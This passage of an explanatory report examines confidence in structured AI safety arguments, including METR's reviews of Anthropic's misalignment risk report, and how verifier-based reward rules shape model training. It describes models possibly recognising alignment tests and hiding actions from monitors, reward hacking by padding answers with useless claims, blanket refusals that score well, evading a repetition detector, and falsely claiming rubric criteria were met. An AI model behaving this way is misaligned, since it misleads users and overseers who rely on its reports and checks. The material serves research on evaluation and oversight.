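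Guiochet and colleagues acknowledge that putting numbers on confidence is controversial, but argue that it helps to find the weak parts of an argument. They vary one input at a time, hold the others fixed and compare the effects on the top claim. In the seven-day fragment, raising each input to 100% by itself has these effects:

| Input raised to 100% | Confidence in the seven-day claim rises from 17% to |
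|---|---|
| Evidence that monitoring works (60%) | 29% |
| Side-claim about the shutdown evidence (70%) | 25% |
| Any one of the three inputs at 80% | 22% |
| Either of the two inputs at 90% | 19% |

This use of the numbers is easier to defend than the 17% itself. When a claim needs every part, the least certain part always offers the biggest gain, so the assessor only has to rank the parts correctly and doesn't need to multiply anything. The calculation becomes useful when the tree also contains alternative lines of argument, because a very doubtful claim may matter little if a second line supports the same conclusion.

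According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby similarly recommend calculating confidence mainly for less critical systems and treating the absolute figures with caution.

### A risk report with eight claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a real argument of this type. Its section on misalignment (AI models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) has eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims.

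Claim 3 is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere, and unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Its four sub-claims are only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training actually used and an assessment of the models' alignment. Claim 3 is stronger than any of the four, which makes sense only if they are separate lines of argument whose support adds up. Claim 5 is that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent harm from other misalignment. Its four sub-claims cover different threats, so it needs all of them to hold. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", works like a side-claim, because the other claims can't establish safety if Anthropic overlooked a way for the models to cause a catastrophe.

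Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low. But they believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

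The reviewers could agree with the conclusion while doubting much of the support for it because the argument has more than one line of reasoning. A misaligned model causes a catastrophe only if it is capable enough, inclined to do harm and able to get past the safeguards, so a strong argument against any one of these conditions is enough to support the conclusion. For illustration, if Anthropic had three independent lines of reasoning that each gave 90% confidence, together they would give 99.9%. A reviewer who trusted only the one about capabilities would have 90% confidence.

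The difference grows as models improve. If a new model reduced confidence in the capability line to 50%, three independent lines would still give 99.5%, but the reviewer relying on that line alone would have only 50%. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, had already relied partly on limited capabilities a year earlier.

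The three lines probably aren't independent either. A sufficiently capable model might recognise an alignment test and behave well during it, and might also hide its actions from monitoring. All three lines therefore assume that the model isn't capable enough to do this. Anthropic's report lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden capabilities, than the company believes.

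Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This doubt is an undercutting defeater for the whole assessment. If the methods would return "low risk" whether the risk was low or high, that finding scores close to zero on the measure of evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby describe. The risk may still be low, but showing that would take other evidence.

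METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A single "accept" or "reject" for either section would have hidden the more useful part of the review.

The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce and publish new evidence than assess structured safety cases. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. A tree of sub-claims helps investigators see where new evidence would change the conclusion most, but it doesn't make a vague claim precise, and nobody can say what evidence would show that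 "somewhat unlikely" was wrong.

### The clinic's report as a tree

The clinic can arrange its decision in the same way. The top claim is that switching its patients to the cheaper drug is safe and worthwhile. Four sub-claims and a side-claim support it. Suppose again that one claim in twenty is false before checking and that the verifier flags 5% of true claims. Suppose also that when the four sub-claims are false, the verifier misses them 2%, 8%, 20% and 50% of the time, respectively.

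| Part of the tree | Evidence | Chance that it is false after the verifier passes it |
|---|---|---|
| The new drug costs less | Price lists | 0.1% |
| It works equally well | Trial results | 0.4% |
| The trial patients resemble the clinic's | Trial and clinic records | 1.1% |
| It is safe with the patients' other medicine | Safety results from a trial | 2.7% |
| Side-claim: nothing else would make the switch a mistake | Answers to questions the clinic wrote before reading the report | The clinic must judge |

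If all four sub-claims pass and are independent, the probability that they are all true is 95.7%. The clinic needs 90% for the top claim, so it must be at least 94% confident in the side-claim. A flat list would have left that judgement out, so the clinic would have treated 95.7% as its confidence in the switch.

The drug-interaction claim contributes more than half of the doubt about the four claims, so it is the best place for a second line of argument. A pharmacist could look up the two drugs in an independent database. If the clinic has 90% confidence in this check, and the check fails independently of the verifier, the doubt about the interaction falls from 2.7% to 0.27%. The clinic then needs only 92% confidence in the side-claim. These figures apply to honest mistakes. The pharmacist's check helps more against an author who chooses what to falsify, because the author has no influence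 over the database.

If the verifier flags one of the four sub-claims, the clinic treats the flag as a defeater and asks the pharmacist to investigate. A flag on one of the other 36 claims doesn't affect the decision unless someone finds a connection to the tree.

The clinic should still read those 36 claims, including the ones that passed. If one of them is that the trial excluded anyone taking the other medicine, the trial's safety results don't support the drug-interaction claim. Unless the pharmacist's database supports that claim by itself, both the claim and the case for switching are unsupported.

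## What models learn when each rule is used as a reward

Developers also use combination rules to train the models that write the reports. A rule that works well on finished texts can fail when used this way, because training changes the texts it is applied to.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each one a score (the reward), and an update makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Many of the studies below use a method called GRPO, which compares each answer with the others in its group:

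advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely, regardless of why they scored well. Suppose one high-scoring answer in a hundred scores well because of padding and the rest because they are accurate. Testing the rule on fixed outputs would reveal little wrong with it. But if padding is easier to learn than accuracy, thousands of updates can make padding the usual way to score well, which researchers call reward hacking.

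### Padding a proportion score

An answer with 2 false claims among 10 has a proportion score of 80%. If the model adds 30 true but useless claims, the score rises to 95%, because only 2 of 40 claims are now false. With the running example's verifier, the average share of passes rises from 80% to 91%. Deleting the two false claims instead would raise that average to 95%. Padding therefore gives three quarters of the gain from deleting the false claims, without requiring the model to identify them.

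*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical language model of that name, calls this "redundancy-induced dilution". It also describes the opposite problem, in which a model avoids penalties by writing short, overcautious answers. The developers tried to prevent both:

1. They merge claims with nearly the same meaning, so a paraphrase doesn't count twice.
2. They give each remaining claim a saliency weight, which is its highest similarity in meaning to any sentence of the answer.
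3. The penalty is the weight of the claims that a search-based checker refuted or could not settle, divided by the weight of all claims.
4. They multiply the penalty by a factor that depends on the answer's medical quality, scored from 0 to 1. The factor is below 1% at a quality of 0.75, 50% at 0.85 and above 99% at 0.95.

The first step stops a model from repeating itself, but it would keep 30 different claims that are true and useless. The saliency weight doesn't measure whether the conclusion depends on a claim. A trivial fact with its own sentence should get a weight near 1, while a dose mentioned in passing in a long sentence may get less. If all the weights were equal, the 30 useless claims would dilute the penalty as much as before.

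The full method worked better than a plain penalty. It cut the share of refuted claims from 4.7% to 2.5%, while the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate comparison, a plain penalty reduced false claims about as much but severely damaged medical reasoning. The developers did not test the weights and the quality factor separately, so the weights may have contributed little.

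Other evidence of padding is mixed. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained a small Llama model with five published methods. One of these, FactGRPO, includes the reward *S*/(1 + *T*), where *S* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims. This favours longer outputs even when the proportion of supported claims stays the same, since 9 of 10 scores 0.82 and 36 of 40 scores 0.88. The full reward also rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography. Yet the trained model wrote slightly fewer claims than the original model (25.4 against 27.6), and irrelevant claims were no more common in its biographies than in those from the other methods that produced long answers. The model didn't learn to pad despite the incentive, though this training run was much shorter than FactGRPO's original run.

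### Rewarding only answers without a contradiction

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, replaced the proportion with an all-or-nothing reward, the binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). An answer *y* to a prompt *x* gets

*r*(*x*, *y*) = 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

This is more lenient than the weakest-link rule with an ordinary fact-checker, because missing evidence doesn't count against an answer. That prevents many false alarms, but it also lets an invented claim earn the full reward if no retrieved document contradicts it.

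They trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, with the larger Qwen3-32B as the verifier. It read each answer alongside eight passages from web pages saved in advance. They compared this reward with four alternatives:

- fine-tuning on the model's own most factual answers
- training on pairs of more and less factual answers
- reinforcement learning with a language model's rating of general quality
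- reinforcement learning with VeriScore, here the share of supported claims

AlpacaEval, in the last column, uses a language model to judge how helpful the answers are. These are the results for the 8B model.

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Most factual answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| Factual pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
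| General quality reward | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

In long answers, Binary RAR reduced false claims only slightly more than the VeriScore reward did. The two differed more in helpfulness, with AlpacaEval scores falling by 1.4% under Binary RAR and 22.8% under VeriScore. The VeriScore model had learned to write true but irrelevant statements, or vague ones that were hard to get wrong. On the 4B model, Binary RAR cut false claims from 66.2% to 37.7%, while VeriScore cut them to 46.9%. VeriScore's AlpacaEval loss was smaller there, at about 8%.

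Training with Binary RAR shortened biographies from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). Incorrect claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5. An average biography would still fail a check that required support for every claim.

Binary RAR and VeriScore differ in their verifiers as well as their rules. VeriScore checks extracted claims one at a time, while Binary RAR's verifier reads the whole response at once. Two further experiments help to separate the effect of the rule from that of the verifier.

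| | Verifier checks each claim | Verifier reads the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Graded reward | VeriScore | Rating from 0 to 10 |
| Pass or fail | Pass if VeriScore reaches 0.5 | Binary RAR |

The rating used the same verifier as Binary RAR, but the model exploited the verifier's preference for certain styles of answer, which suggests that the pass-or-fail rule itself helps. When the verifier checked claims separately, a pass-or-fail rule with a 0.5 threshold still made answers less helpful, but that threshold is closer to a majority rule. The study didn't test a reward that required every separately checked claim to pass, so the results don't show how the weakest-link rule would perform as a reward.

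The amount of training may also have affected the comparison. Chen and colleagues stopped training when a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any general benchmark, yet the VeriScore model they report had lost more than 20% on AlpacaEval.

### Why short answers and refusals pay

An all-or-nothing reward favours short answers for the same reason that the weakest-link rule does. If the checker wrongly flags 5% of true claims, an answer with 10 true claims passes about 60% of the time, and one with 40 passes about 13%. "I don't know" always passes because it contains no claims to flag, so a model that maximised only this reward would refuse every question.

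Developers counteract this with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The training objective becomes

average reward − β × KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(*r*/β), where *r* is that answer's average reward.

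If the verifier never errs, *r* is 1 for every acceptable answer, so a long true answer gets the same factor as a short one. With false alarms, the 10-claim answer has an average reward of 0.60 and the 40-claim answer only 0.13. Even with β at 0.1, far above the values in these experiments, the ideal solution would multiply the ratio of the short answer's probability to the long one's by about 110. Real training stops well short of that solution, but it moves toward it.

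Chen and colleagues saw this in one test, where the model gave brief, uninformative answers when β was 0.001. Raising β to 0.003 prevented it.

Some refusals are useful because they replace wrong answers. After training with Binary RAR, the 8B model declined 55% of questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Most were questions it would have got wrong, so its wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%. When the prompt required a guess, it was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not lost knowledge. But a refusal earns the same reward as a correct answer, so only the penalty for moving away from the original model limits how often it refuses.

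A reward can instead give more points for a correct answer. KnowRL, another method that Amatya and colleagues tested, gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. In theory, a model whose chance of being right is *p* should answer when 2*p* − (1 − *p*) > 1, or *p* > 2/3. But the model ended up constantly refusing whenever the researchers used the published code's learning rate or skipped a preliminary round of fine-tuning.

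Very short answers can also make a proportion score look good. A model trained with a third method, FAITH, wrote biographies of about one sentence that averaged 0.4 supported claims. It had the highest precision of all the models and by far the lowest F1@K.

### Rewarding coverage with a checklist

To discourage refusal, the reward must also depend on whether an answer contains what it should. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, did this with a rubric for each question that lists required and optional points. Two language models drafted each rubric, and a third merged the drafts. The coverage score *C* is 0.8 times the share of required points covered, plus up to 0.2 for optional points if the answer covers every required one.

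Their combined reward is

0.5*G* + 0.4*C* + 0.1*R*.

*G* is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise. *R* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer over one from the original model. Qwen3-4B changed as follows under three of the rewards.

| Reward | Answers with every sentence supported | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
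| *G* alone | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| *C* alone | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

Rewarding support alone made answers safer but less complete. The effect was stronger on an 8B model from DeepSeek, where coverage fell from 36.4% to 16.3%. In early runs, that model's answers shortened so quickly that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones. Rewarding coverage alone made answers more complete but less safe, and more than nine in ten contained an unsupported sentence. The combined reward improved both measures on both models.

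The combined reward still does little to discourage a decisive lie. An answer that covers the whole checklist and wins the comparison but contains one false sentence earns 0 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, the same as an answer that contains only true statements but covers none of the checklist and loses the comparison. After the first unsupported sentence, further ones don't lower the reward, because *G* is already zero.

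### Summing the steps or crediting the worst one

Step rewards create similar problems in mathematical reasoning. Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that this taught a model to think about problems without solving them. Their alternative, PURE, assigns the lowest step score to every step up to and including the worst one, and gives later steps no credit. The scores below are invented to show the difference.

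| Step | Score | Credit from summing | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the problem | 0.8 | 1.3 | −0.4 |
| Outline a plan | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Calculate correctly | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Calculate wrongly | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| State the wrong answer | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Summing makes the two planning steps more likely and all the calculations less likely, including the correct one. After enough updates, the model plans and then stops. Taking the minimum makes every step that led to the mistake less likely, which is closer to what happens when the reward depends only on the answer.

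The researchers trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 competition problems, with a process reward model based on OpenAI's human step labels. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 39.5% on five benchmarks. When its step rewards were summed, training collapsed at update 25, and the average had fallen to about 30% by update 80. When the minimum step reward was used instead, training remained stable for over 200 updates and the average reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from rewarding right answers alone. Using the minimum also matched that method's accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% as many updates.

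Adding answer-based rewards for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, and the average over the other four rose by less than a point. The mixture also gave the other two models their best averages, by two to three points.

The minimum removes the benefit of adding good steps, but a model can still gain by leaving out bad ones. In the invented example, a solution that stops after the plan has a minimum of 0.8. PURE eventually failed in this way when it relied on step scores alone. Around update 270, the step reward rose while accuracy fell sharply, and the model began to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday", or nothing. Each step's score did not depend on whether any steps followed it.

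*Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared the minimum step score with the average as a reward on medical questions, keeping everything else unchanged. Training on the minimum raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points, while training on the average left it 0.9 points below the original model, even though the reward was close to its maximum of 1. Averaging lets good steps hide a bad one. For example, steps scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an average of 0.70, and adding seven steps at 0.95 raises the average to 0.88 but leaves the minimum at 0.3. The paper also gave zero reward to any solution without a readable answer, which rules out the empty responses that PURE produced.

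Other studies found the same two kinds of failure. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the model wrote more and more steps when the reward included the average step score, but wrote one-step solutions under another step reward without penalties. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), models earned reward for correct steps that added no information. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent that kept gathering evidence but often stopped before producing a result. Phasing out the step reward partway through training reduced the problem.

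### Whether training teaches deception

All these rules reward a falsehood that the verifier misses as if it were true. Training can therefore favour such falsehoods, even without any intent to deceive. Suppose a model writes four kinds of falsehood equally often, and the verifier misses them 2%, 8%, 20% and 50% of the time, as in the clinic's example. If training keeps each kind in proportion to how often it passes, the kind missed 50% of the time makes up 62.5% of the falsehoods that remain. The average miss rate rises from 20% to 37%, and a second round raises it to 45%. The total number of falsehoods may fall at the same time, so a lower error rate doesn't rule out a higher miss rate.

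*OPD Before RL* (2026) provides the closest evidence of such learning. A model trained with rubric rewards increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric, even when the requested derivation was missing. The judge could give these answers high scores. The researchers regraded them with a judge that had to quote the supporting text for each criterion. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar problem in a model whose long, repetitive answers passed the answer check. When they penalised repetition, the model learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed. Both models learned to get past a check, but neither study shows that a model tried to spread a claim it judged to be false.

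Some results suggest that training does more than teach models to exploit the verifier. Chen and colleagues measured false claims with GPT-4.1 mini, which wasn't used in the training, and found a large drop. But GPT-4.1 mini may make some of the same errors as the training verifier.

*Baichuan-M3* compares what the model wrote with what it appeared to know. After training, 44.9% of the model's refuted claims agreed with its internal knowledge, a higher share than before. The paper concludes that most remaining errors are honest, but more than half of the refuted claims at least partly disagreed with that knowledge, and the test doesn't show why.

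Rewarding only the final answer doesn't penalize false reasoning. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, identified the factual answer in 51.8% of test questions, compared with 70.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no large-scale training with this kind of reward. The models may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove the reward caused the gap. In a more direct comparison on the same training data, adding a factuality reward for each step produced more factual reasoning than rewarding the answer alone. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures, without testing it, that answer-only rewards also teach models to guess an answer and check it instead of deriving it.

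Training can also reward omission. A report that leaves out a dangerous drug interaction loses nothing under a proportion score and is slightly more likely to pass under an all-or-nothing reward. A checklist reward discourages this only if the interaction is on the list.

None of these studies trained the same model under each rule and then had people examine the falsehoods that still passed. Most used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and a more capable model might find weaknesses in a verifier that these did not. If a developer used a verifier in training, the catch rate measured before training may no longer apply to the trained model. The user should measure it again on that model's outputs, with people or an unrelated verifier deciding which claims are false.
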